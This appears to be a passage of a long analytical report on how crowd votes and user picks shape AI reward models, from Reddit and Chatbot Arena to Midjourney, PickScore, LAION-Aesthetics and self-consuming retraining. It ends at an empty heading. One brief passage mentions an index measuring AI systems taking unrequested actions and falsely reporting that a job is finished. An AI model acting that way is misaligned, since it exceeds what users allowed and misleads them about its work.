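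According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a random upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Random downvotes led to more downvotes, but also to more upvotes from people correcting them, and the two roughly cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports little evidence that the extra upvotes came from a high score attracting more generous voters. The share of upvotes rose within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was people changing their opinions.

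In the formula above, 25% more upvotes adds $\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32$ before rounding, which would raise an answer's score by a whole point about a third of the time. Two equally good answers that should have tied would then become a training pair, with one labeled better by luck. Askell and colleagues' Reddit pairs are more vulnerable to this, because any difference in votes was enough to form a pair. Stanford's researchers suggest training only on pairs where one comment has, say, twice the other's score, which should screen out most effects of this size.

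The percentages may not apply to Reddit or Stack Exchange. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not IT or economics, so it may be weaker on Stack Exchange, where many questions are technical. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, asked whether the upward bias was specific to the site studied.

This kind of luck is also mostly noise, which a reward model can average out over millions of pairs. The problem is more serious when early voters share a taste, perhaps for quick jokes or a confident tone. Later voters then add to the lead, and the labels overstate how many people would have liked the comment on their own. According to Stanford's documentation, independent votes might have produced different labels.

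### Votes without a visible score

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. The visitor sees no earlier votes on the answers that could influence the choice, and neither answer has had more time to collect votes.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking, but here the formula scores models rather than single answers. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, describes the calculation as a logistic regression. For each battle, the model on the left is coded as +1, the model on the right as −1, and every other model as 0. The regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This method takes opponents' strength into account, whereas averaging each model's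 win rate would overrate models that had faced weak opponents. Arena rescales the results so that a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles and a 20-point lead means winning 53%.

Arena's organisers found early on that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But a single score per model hides much disagreement among voters. When researchers computed separate rankings for 115 active voters, the rankings differed greatly from the overall one.

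### Length, formatting and tone

By 2024 LMSYS had noticed that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. To find out whether presentation was responsible, the group added four features to the regression: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature it used the relative difference

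$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

which it then normalised. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model's answer. Even this modest advantage can change a model's rank considerably on a crowded leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had shared sixth place, but after the correction they came fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. The top of the table barely changed, and OpenAI's leading model stayed first.

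LMSYS warns that the correction might also remove some real quality. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right. The correction also changes only the ranking, not the votes, so a reward model trained on those votes still learns to favour long answers.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Google model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. The researchers attributed their narrow loss to very negative answers to users who ask the chatbot to insult them. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression accounted for everything else, and tone mattered much less than length. Cheerful answers aren't necessarily sycophantic,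 but a reward model that learns to favour cheerfulness may have trouble distinguishing the two.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When accuracy was scored separately from other qualities, language models became better judges, but crowd-sourced judgements did not improve significantly.

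Blind voting removes herding but not voters' taste for surface style. That taste probably affected the older votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange too. Askell and colleagues suspected that models trained only to predict which text won had picked up "trivial" features such as length. Arena votes may depend even more on presentation, because a visitor usually has only the two answers to go on, while a Stack Exchange voter may have tried the suggested fix before voting. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples introduced a significant formatting bias even when they made up less than 1% of the preference data.

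### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted the model's second place on Arena, then called LMArena. An "experimental" version had earned that ranking, and Meta had released a different one. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

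Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". Meta replied that it tried many kinds of variants.

The released version later ranked 32nd. Arena's style correction had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting, as Arena measures them, probably explain a small part of the gap. Tone may explain some of the rest, as the experimental version also did worse when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone together. The experimental version may also have been better at some things. Meta hasn't published how it tuned the two versions. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models often had very close scores, so the thirty-place gap overstates the difference between the versions.

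Meta tuned a model to win votes and succeeded. But it didn't give its users that model, so in this case the votes affected Meta's advertising more than its product.

### Testing many versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. A company could test as many variants as Arena had room for and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

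This is best-of-N sampling with whole models in place of answers. Every score contains some sampling error, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if the models are identical. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

How much a company can gain by luck is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation does little to settle this, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the error ranges of the two identical models overlapped. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

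A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. The error ranges on the duplicate model imply a standard error of about 10 points. With that much error, the best of ten identical models would score about 15 points too high. Gaining 100 points by picking the best of ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points.

But companies don't test identical models. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that Cohere's internal tests had rated as strong candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, although their error ranges also overlap slightly. Arena says that any sizeable gain has to come from real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is right if votes measure quality, but they may partly measure length and cheerfulness. In that case, a company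 that picks the winner of 27 variants is partly selecting for those traits, and fresh votes won't correct the choice because the new voters have the same tastes. A choice among 27 versions can carry up to 4.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for an ordinary A/B test.

Companies also get data from Arena. Those that run their own models receive every prompt visitors send to those models, while others may have to request a share. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They estimate that 83 open-weight models (whose weights anybody can download) received a combined 29.7%, and fully open-source models a further 8.9%. Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%. The researchers' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so this disagreement is mostly about what counts as open.

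To test how useful the data is, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on three data mixtures. They compared each resulting model with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
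| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model improved a lot on questions like Arena's but did not improve on the exam. Arena points out that a language model, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. ArenaHard's rankings usually match Arena's closely, but they may not for a model trained on this kind of data. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned what voters like or what they ask. Many prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

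Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it promised to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose the version voters like best.

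### Arena as a business

Arena now earns its money from the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue and that every major lab used the leaderboard. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The service uses visitors' feedback to give developers a detailed analysis of their models' performance, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the funding. Developers can therefore learn what to change from the votes without training on them. Arena has an obvious conflict of interest, though its customers would soon have little use for a ranking that people believed was for sale.

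*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), citing Singh and colleagues, concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. That seems too strong a criticism of the votes, given the early agreement between voters and experts and how little correcting for style changed the top rankings. The criticism is fairer for long tasks, where a visitor comparing two answers may be unable to tell whether a model did what it reported.

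Arena has also expanded from preference votes to measures of factual accuracy and of how well models carry out tasks, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The Alignment Index, which it released with the October funding, covers unrequested actions, misattributed statements, and false reports that a job is finished.

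## Image picks: Midjourney, Pick-a-Pic and aesthetic scores

Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, but people who generate pictures routinely choose among several. Midjourney, an image generator, typically responds to a prompt with four pictures, and the user decides which, if any, to keep. These picks come from people using the product for their own purposes, as thumbs-up ratings do. They also come with rejected alternatives made from the same prompt, as Arena's votes do, which makes them unusually good for training a reward model.

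### From a click to a training example

In early 2023, people used Midjourney through a bot on the chat service Discord. For *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected 693,528 prompts from one Discord channel over about five weeks. The bot answered each prompt with a grid of four small pictures, and a user who liked one could send an "upscale" command to get a larger version. Users did so for 25% of prompts.

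A developer who wanted to train a reward model on upscales could treat each one as a choice among four. If the pictures have scores $r_1$ to $r_4$, the chance that the user picks picture $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

With only two pictures, this is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't cover the 75% of prompts where nobody upscaled anything. Those users may have disliked all four pictures or just been trying out wordings, so the developer has to decide whether to count these prompts as rejections or ignore them.

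An upscale isn't always praise either, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that people sometimes upscale a picture because it is hilariously bad. To see how much the picks had in common, they trained one model to predict from the picture alone whether somebody had upscaled it, and another to predict this from the prompt alone. The first was right 55.6% of the time and the second 58.2%, where chance would give 50%. So whether people upscale a picture seems to depend mostly on what they wanted at the time. But a reward model trained on millions of picks can still learn whatever slight preferences people share.

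Prompts that led to upscales were longer (16.7 words against 14.8) and contained more of what the researchers call "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add nothing to the scene. Users' prompts also changed in predictable ways as they kept trying for the same picture, partly because they added details they had forgotten and probably partly because they learned which wording suited Midjourney. The researchers therefore warn against treating upscaled pictures and their prompts as free training data, since a model trained on them could become even more like the one users had adapted to.

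Users can also "like" pictures on Midjourney's public Explore page, or rank pairs of pictures on a separate page. A like doesn't compare the picture with another, and pictures can only get likes if people come across them. Ranked pairs avoid both problems, but the person ranking them usually didn't write the prompts and has no use for the pictures.

### What Midjourney has confirmed

Midjourney holds "rating parties" before it releases a new model. Its *V7 Rating Party* notice for the second round told users that the first round had been more about learning what was "bad" and this one was about learning what was "good". Users saw two pictures made from random community prompts and chose the one they found more beautiful or skipped the pair. For the third round, Midjourney showed pairs with strongly different aesthetics to calibrate its personalisation. It also asked users to fill in a demographic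 survey, which it said helps balance the default look across the different kinds of people in its community. The *V8 Rating Party* notice describes the same procedure in very similar wording, which still refers to V7.

People were asked which picture was more beautiful, not which one better fit the prompt. A model can learn a lot about beauty from their answers, but very little about following the prompt.

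Midjourney's founder, David Holz, has also described ratings as a step in making a new version. CEOInterviews' *David Holz on model development* quotes remarks from September 2023, when the company had unreleased variants of its fifth model that made better-looking but slightly less coherent pictures. Holz said that Midjourney could ask everyone to rate things "and then call it a 5.5".

It is therefore well established that users' ratings influence Midjourney's models. In its notices, the company doesn't specify whether it uses the ratings to filter training pictures, train a reward model or choose between finished versions, and it doesn't mention upscales at all. Some observers guessed in 2023 that Midjourney was using upscales as a reward in reinforcement learning, reasoning that it would be a waste not to. Their guess is plausible, but it is based only on the company's incentives.

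### Pick-a-Pic and PickScore

Outside researchers can't examine Midjourney's ratings, but Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset from 2023, records the same kind of choice. Pick-a-Pic collected its data through a web app where anyone could type a prompt and choose the generated picture they preferred. It then used those choices to train PickScore, a reward model that other developers have since used widely.

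PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that turns a text or a picture into a list of numbers, so that a picture and a caption that fits it get similar lists. For a prompt $x$ and a picture $y$, the score is

$$r(x,y) = T \cdot \big(E_{\text{text}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{image}}(y)\big)$$

where $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ are the two lists, the dot between them multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and $T$ is a scaling factor. Training changes the lists so that the picture a user chose scores higher than the one the user rejected. A picture can therefore gain points by matching the prompt better or by having a look that people like under any prompt.

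The app's users were anonymous, and people who sought out a free image generator in 2023 were probably more interested in AI than most people. They also typed whatever prompts they liked. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), mention an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

Two other common reward models, ImageReward and HPS, rely on judgments from annotators rather than from people making pictures for themselves. ImageReward's annotators scored each picture on fit to the prompt, realism and harmlessness, then ranked the pictures overall. HPS's annotators ranked groups of pictures from ten generators and prioritized image quality over fit to the prompt.

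### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

An aesthetic score can also affect a model before anyone has used it. Christoph Schuhmann founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to make open datasets and models. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, contains 5.86 billion captioned pictures from the web. Schuhmann also trained a small network, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, to estimate how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION used the predictor to select pictures with higher scores, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on that selection.

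Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor to three datasets.

| Dataset | Pictures | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
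| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

Schuhmann included each dataset once because the results best suited his "subjective taste". Each picture's score then had the same weight in training, whether it was the average of 210 photographers' votes or one volunteer's opinion. In the second dataset, the 50 busiest volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, their taste probably leans towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

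The photography votes differed from the others because contest members judged how good a photograph was for a given theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs on themes like fear got lower scores. The paper that introduced these votes also found that the pictures people disagreed about tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only from averages, which hide this disagreement. If half the voters give a picture 9 and the other half give it 2, it averages 5.5, the same as a picture that everybody finds passable.

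Taylor and colleagues then examined which pictures the predictor rates highly. They used a cut-off of 6.5, which developers often use to select high-quality pictures. About 625,000 of the roughly 1.2 billion pictures in LAION's selection score that high, or about one in 2,000. Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to pass the cut-off, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

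Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, the predictor scored only 177 at 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art. In another collection, mostly of Western art from the 1850s to the 1950s, the predictor gave a score of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but to just one of 762 by Picasso and none of the 479 by Dalí.

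The researchers interpret this pattern as an imperial, realist and male "gaze". The evidence is strongest for realism, since none of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap between cultures may come from the medium. A photograph of a Greek vase in a display case looks little like a landscape, and European sculpture also scored poorly. The male gaze is harder to establish from these figures. Nude paintings scored well below portraits, and only three of 1,923 reached 6.5, although one would expect them to score higher if the predictor mainly rewarded female nudity.

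The audit also concerns the pictures that pass the filter, and a generator trained on them could still produce different ones. The photographers who supplied most of the scored pictures had never used an image generator, because no good ones existed. The predictor is an example of popularity selection only in the loose sense that votes on a contest site before 2012 affected what Stable Diffusion learned to draw in 2022. Developers also use the predictor to evaluate new generators, so a model that departs from this taste can look worse in tests.

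### Pushing the scores as high as they will go

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what reward models favour by searching for the pictures they score highest. With the same prompt $p$, an image generator turns different starting noise $\varepsilon$ into a different picture. The researchers left three generators unchanged and adjusted only the noise, step by step, in the direction that raised the reward:

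$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \, \nabla_{\varepsilon_t} \big[ K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p) \big]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $R$ is the reward model, $\eta$ is the step size, and $K$ is a term that constrains the noise. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 raises the reward, and setting it to −1 lowers it. For comparison, the researchers used a reward that wasn't trained on any data and simply increases fine detail.

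To test for sexualisation, they used prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", and had a classifier judge each picture before and after. PickScore had the largest effect of any reward model, raising the share of pictures judged "not safe for work" by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier has four levels, from neutral to high, and the researchers counted anything above neutral, so many of these pictures may have been only mildly suggestive. But they also measured bare skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men, and some of the pictures they show include nudity.

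They also tested whether optimisation changed a person's apparent race when the prompt didn't mention it, as in "a photo of a doctor". The table shows the percentage of pictures that a classifier labelled White after optimisation, for each label it had given them before.

| Reward | Black at the start | Asian at the start | Latino at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% |
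| Plain CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 5.7% | 15.6% | 38.5% |
| Fine detail only | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% |

HPS and ImageReward turned most people in the images White. PickScore did so far less often, averaging 21% across the three groups, compared with 20% for the reward that only added detail. PickScore started as a CLIP model, so users' picks may even have weakened a bias that CLIP already had.

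The reward model trained on people's own picks therefore sexualised women the most, while the two trained on annotators' rankings did the most whitening. The raters may not be the cause in either case, because the reward models also differ in their prompts, pictures and training. HPS's developers, for example, had used a language model to edit bias out of their prompts.

The classifier could have mistaken brighter lighting for lighter skin in some pictures, but a separate test makes it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. In that test, HPS and ImageReward scored existing sets of faces that differed mainly in race or gender. They generally ranked White faces highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". Scores were also higher for male faces in mostly male occupations and for female faces in mostly female ones.

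Searching for high-scoring noise probably exaggerates a reward model's biases compared with, say, picking the best of four pictures. The experiment also reveals nothing about Midjourney, whose reward models, if it has any, are private. But developers use these open reward models to filter data, fine-tune generators and choose which pictures to show, and the biases would affect all three.

### The television showroom

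When people choose between two generated pictures, they tend to pick the brighter, more colourful and more detailed one, with a single clear subject in the middle, though few would want every picture to look like that. The comparison itself may cause this. Shops often set display televisions to their brightest and most vivid because a more natural picture looks dull next to the others, and in the music industry's "loudness war", tracks got louder so as not to sound weak after the one before.

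The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who ranked 5,445 pairs of images for Midjourney in about a week in 2024, reported that it took deliberate effort not to keep choosing the glossy but unoriginal picture, particularly after a long run of ratings. This is one person's report, but it is a fairly direct example of a quick vote differing from what the voter would endorse on reflection.

Gwern also argued that companies are optimising for the wrong thing. Someone who generates 100 pictures and keeps one needs the best to be excellent and doesn't much care about the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that picture quality follows a bell curve for two generators, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for A, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for B. If raters compare one random picture from each, A wins 69% of the time. But if a user generates four pictures and keeps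 the best, that picture scores about 1.5 on average with A and 2.1 with B. With 100 pictures, the best scores about 2.3 on average with A and 5.0 with B.

Midjourney users choose from four pictures, which in this example is enough to make the more varied generator better for them. A contest between single pictures would still select the other generator. A reward model trained on upscales has the same problem. It can learn which of four pictures people prefer, but it scores each picture separately, so training a generator to raise the average score doesn't reward it for keeping the four different. Repeated rounds of picking and retraining can narrow the output further.

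Holz appears to have noticed something similar. Gwern's *‘Midjourney’ directory*, a list of links, describes a post by Holz as being about "the perverse effect of optimizing for user ratings of images". The wording is Gwern's, so it is only weak evidence of what Holz thinks.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether generators tuned for general aesthetic appeal could still make ugly pictures. They requested low-quality or emotionally negative images, which an artist might want for an anti-war poster. The generators often produced conventionally beautiful pictures anyway, which is a failure to follow an explicit request as well as a loss of variety.

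The showroom explanation still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Newer generators also differ from older, stranger ones in their training data and architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ratings. A better test would have people choose between single pictures from two generators, then between sets of fifty from each, and measure how often the two choices conflict.

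### Default images

Midjourney sometimes produces nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, call these pictures "default images". In one of their examples, a user who enters "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, might get a painting of a woman with a cloud covering her face.

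The researchers first wrote prompts that they expected Midjourney not to understand, and identified ten default images that recurred in the results. They then analysed 748,368 images made from Midjourney users' own prompts. They grouped images that looked alike, kept the groups whose prompts had little in common, and found default images there too.

The researchers attribute these default images mainly to words that the model doesn't recognize or that don't evoke a strong image, which make it fall back on common visual patterns. A generator that nobody had ever rated could do the same, so the images may not show Midjourney's taste in its purest form, even though the prompt contributes almost nothing to them. Users' ratings may have influenced which images Midjourney falls back on, but testing that would require the same model from before and after the company trained it on ratings. Most users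 probably never see a default image, because a single familiar word in the prompt usually prevents one.

### Krea's answer to the "AI look"

In 2025 the company Krea and Black Forest Labs (BFL), a developer of open image models, tried to build a generator without the glossy look. The announcement, BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, promised to overcome the "oversaturated 'AI look'". *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's explanation that developers had concentrated on correctness, such as the right number of fingers and legible text, and neglected style. Krea also said that developers had chosen training pictures with the same few scoring models. It found that one of these, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, was heavily biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, which partly matches a later audit by Taylor and colleagues.

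Krea also objected to pooling people's preferences. If one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawing, a model could learn to please either, but training it on both users' votes gives a compromise that suits neither. Krea considered large and varied data helpful for text and anatomy, where there is a right answer, but wanted the data for style to reflect one deliberate taste. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's account, fewer than a million examples were enough for this stage of training.

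The evidence that it worked is informal. *The rise of opinionated models* had a language model describe three photographs, gave the descriptions to Krea's model and OpenAI's, and preferred Krea's pictures, although OpenAI's followed the descriptions more closely. OpenAI's portrait had the shiny skin and blurred background typical of the AI look, but the description had specified a blurred background, so only the skin counts against it.

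An opinionated model also replaces the taste of the majority with the taste of a few people at a company. Krea aimed for variety instead in its next models. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, says the company used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, because a filter may reject motion blur that a photographer intended. People inside the company who knew the model's quirks provided all the human preference labels for one stage of training.

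Even so, training on rewards kept making the system's output more uniform. Krea 2 includes a "prompt expander", a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the image generator. Lee and colleagues found that the expander could settle on one safe house style when they trained it on the quality of the resulting pictures. They added a reward for variety among pictures made from the same prompt. Variety quickly collapsed when they reduced the weight of that reward too far, so they kept it on throughout training. This is better evidence than most that aesthetic rewards cause homogenisation, because the developers changed one weight and observed the result, though they don't report how much variety was lost.

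### Personalisation

To account for differences in taste, Midjourney let users train their own profiles, releasing the first version in June 2024. The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains that most prompts leave a lot unspecified, and that Midjourney had been filling the gaps with defaults that generally reflected the community's combined preferences and biases. With personalisation on, it fills them using the user's own rankings and likes. Users needed at least 200 of these to start, and could set the strength of the effect from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100.

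In December 2024 Midjourney reduced the minimum for a profile to 40 ratings. The Decoder reported that profiles became fairly stable at around 200 ratings, though 2,000 still gave better results. Holz said that users "shouldn't practically need 10,000 anymore", which suggests that some had been doing about that many.

Gwern found that personalisation helped against what many call the Midjourney look, which has many colours and a single centred figure, often a sexualised woman. But ratings beyond about the first 400 seemed to add very little. The ranking page mostly showed two unrelated pictures, such as a swimsuit model and an abstract painting. A choice between those reveals almost nothing, because the rater might be reacting to the subject, the medium, the colours or a mangled hand. Gwern wanted pairs that differed only in style.

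The page also kept asking questions that it should have been able to answer by then. If a system is 95% sure which picture somebody will choose, the choice provides on average

$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

of information, compared with one bit when the odds are even. By this measure, one well-chosen pair is worth more than three predictable ones. Gwern guessed that 50 good comparisons might do more than 1,500 of Midjourney's, and suspected that the page might be serving the company's need for ratings more than the user's. A user who replied had ranked about 2,000 pictures and agreed that most were bad, but said that the resulting profile had somehow captured a taste for narrative detail that was hard to put into words.

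Personalisation deals with Krea's objection to pooling for people who are willing to rate pictures, but everyone else still gets the default. It does less about the showroom problem, because users build their profiles from the same quick side-by-side choices. Someone who picks the glossier picture 200 times out of habit will get a profile that makes all their images glossy.

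## Retraining on what users picked: how variety shrinks

When someone upscales one of Midjourney's four pictures, that picture can become training data for another model. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that people upscaled on Midjourney's Discord server, so a developer who trains on it doesn't see the ones they rejected. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers repeatedly train each new model on the outputs people picked from the previous one. They proved that the models come to behave as if trained by reinforcement learning to please those users, even without a reward model or a record of the rejected pictures.

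### Two styles

Suppose a model draws half its pictures in style A and half in style B. Users see random pairs and keep one picture from each. When a pair contains both styles, 60% of users keep A. The developer trains a new model on the kept pictures, and the new model reproduces their proportions exactly.

If A's share is $p$, a pair contains two A's with probability $p^2$ and one of each style with probability $2p(1-p)$. A's share of the kept pictures is therefore

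$$p' = p^2 + 0.6 \cdot 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

A goes from 50% to 55% in one round. It reaches 74% after five rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

Throughout, a survey would find tastes divided 60 to 40, and 40% of the people who see both styles keep B. But the share of pairs that contain both styles falls from half at the start to about a fifth after ten rounds, and by then most users are choosing between two A's.

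### The general rule

Ferbach and colleagues let users choose among any number $K$ of candidates, using the same choice formula as for Midjourney's grid, where the score $r(x)$ is how much users favour output $x$. Let $p_t(x)$ be the chance that the model in round $t$ produces $x$, and let $W_t(x)$ be the average chance that users pick $x$ when it appears beside $K-1$ random outputs of the same model. The next model then has

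$$p_{t+1}(x) = K \, W_t(x) \, p_t(x)$$

The factor $K \, W_t(x)$ is above 1 for outputs that tend to beat their rivals and below 1 for outputs that tend to lose. It is always below $K$, so one round of choosing among four pictures can't make any picture more than four times as common.

In the example, $K$ is 2 and A leads B by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. If everyone has this same mild preference for A, A's share grows faster with more candidates. Four candidates would raise it from 50% to 57.5% in the first round, and an unlimited number would raise it to 60%.

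With unlimited candidates, each round multiplies every output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After $t$ rounds, the result is exactly what reinforcement learning gives with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds therefore correspond to $\beta = 0.1$, a fairly weak penalty. Each retraining has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even if nobody decided to weaken it.

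The proof also gives a minimum for how fast users' approval rises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward among the first model's possible outputs. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, which measures how much the outputs differ in appeal. In the long run, picking drives the variance to zero and the average reward to its maximum.

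More than one picture can survive this process. If the first model can produce top-scoring outputs, later models converge on those outputs in their original proportions, so a thousand pictures tied for the top score would all survive. Exact ties are probably rare, though, and even a small difference in appeal decides the outcome if the process runs long enough.

How long this takes is hard to say. The Midjourney study of upscales found that a picture on its own predicted users' choices only slightly better than chance, so selection may have only a weak effect in any one round. The proof also assumes that each model copies its training data perfectly. Real models don't, and earlier studies found that repeatedly retraining a model on its own outputs can degrade it even when nobody picks among those outputs. A loss of variety in real models is therefore not enough to show that users' picks caused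 it.

### Mixing in real data

Developers rarely train only on outputs that users picked. In the two-style example, suppose each round's training data also includes some real pictures, half in each style. The table shows style A's share.

| Rounds | Picked outputs only | 10% real pictures | 50% real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% | 55% |

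When the training set also includes real data, A's share settles at a level where the two influences balance. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result in general. Users' approval still ends up higher than it was at the start, and the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data as long as picked outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, which is half for pairs and a quarter for sets of four. At or above that share, the guarantee no longer applies, though the model may still be fine. The last column of the table is exactly at the limit for pairs, and A's share there hardly changes.

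The guarantee also depends on the real data staying the same. If a developer collects new pictures from the web for each round of retraining, more and more of them will be AI-generated pictures that people chose to post, so the supposedly real data may drift in the same direction.

For their main experiment, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500, using a classifier's scores in place of users' choices. When the score was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, the model produced almost only planes within ten rounds.

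They then scored pictures by how confident the classifier was in whichever class it recognised. This rule wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the model's output became steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed close to even and the average score still rose. The experiment shows that the proof's result also holds for a real, imperfect model, but not that people's choices follow the formula, because no people took part.

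### Hostile picks and divided tastes

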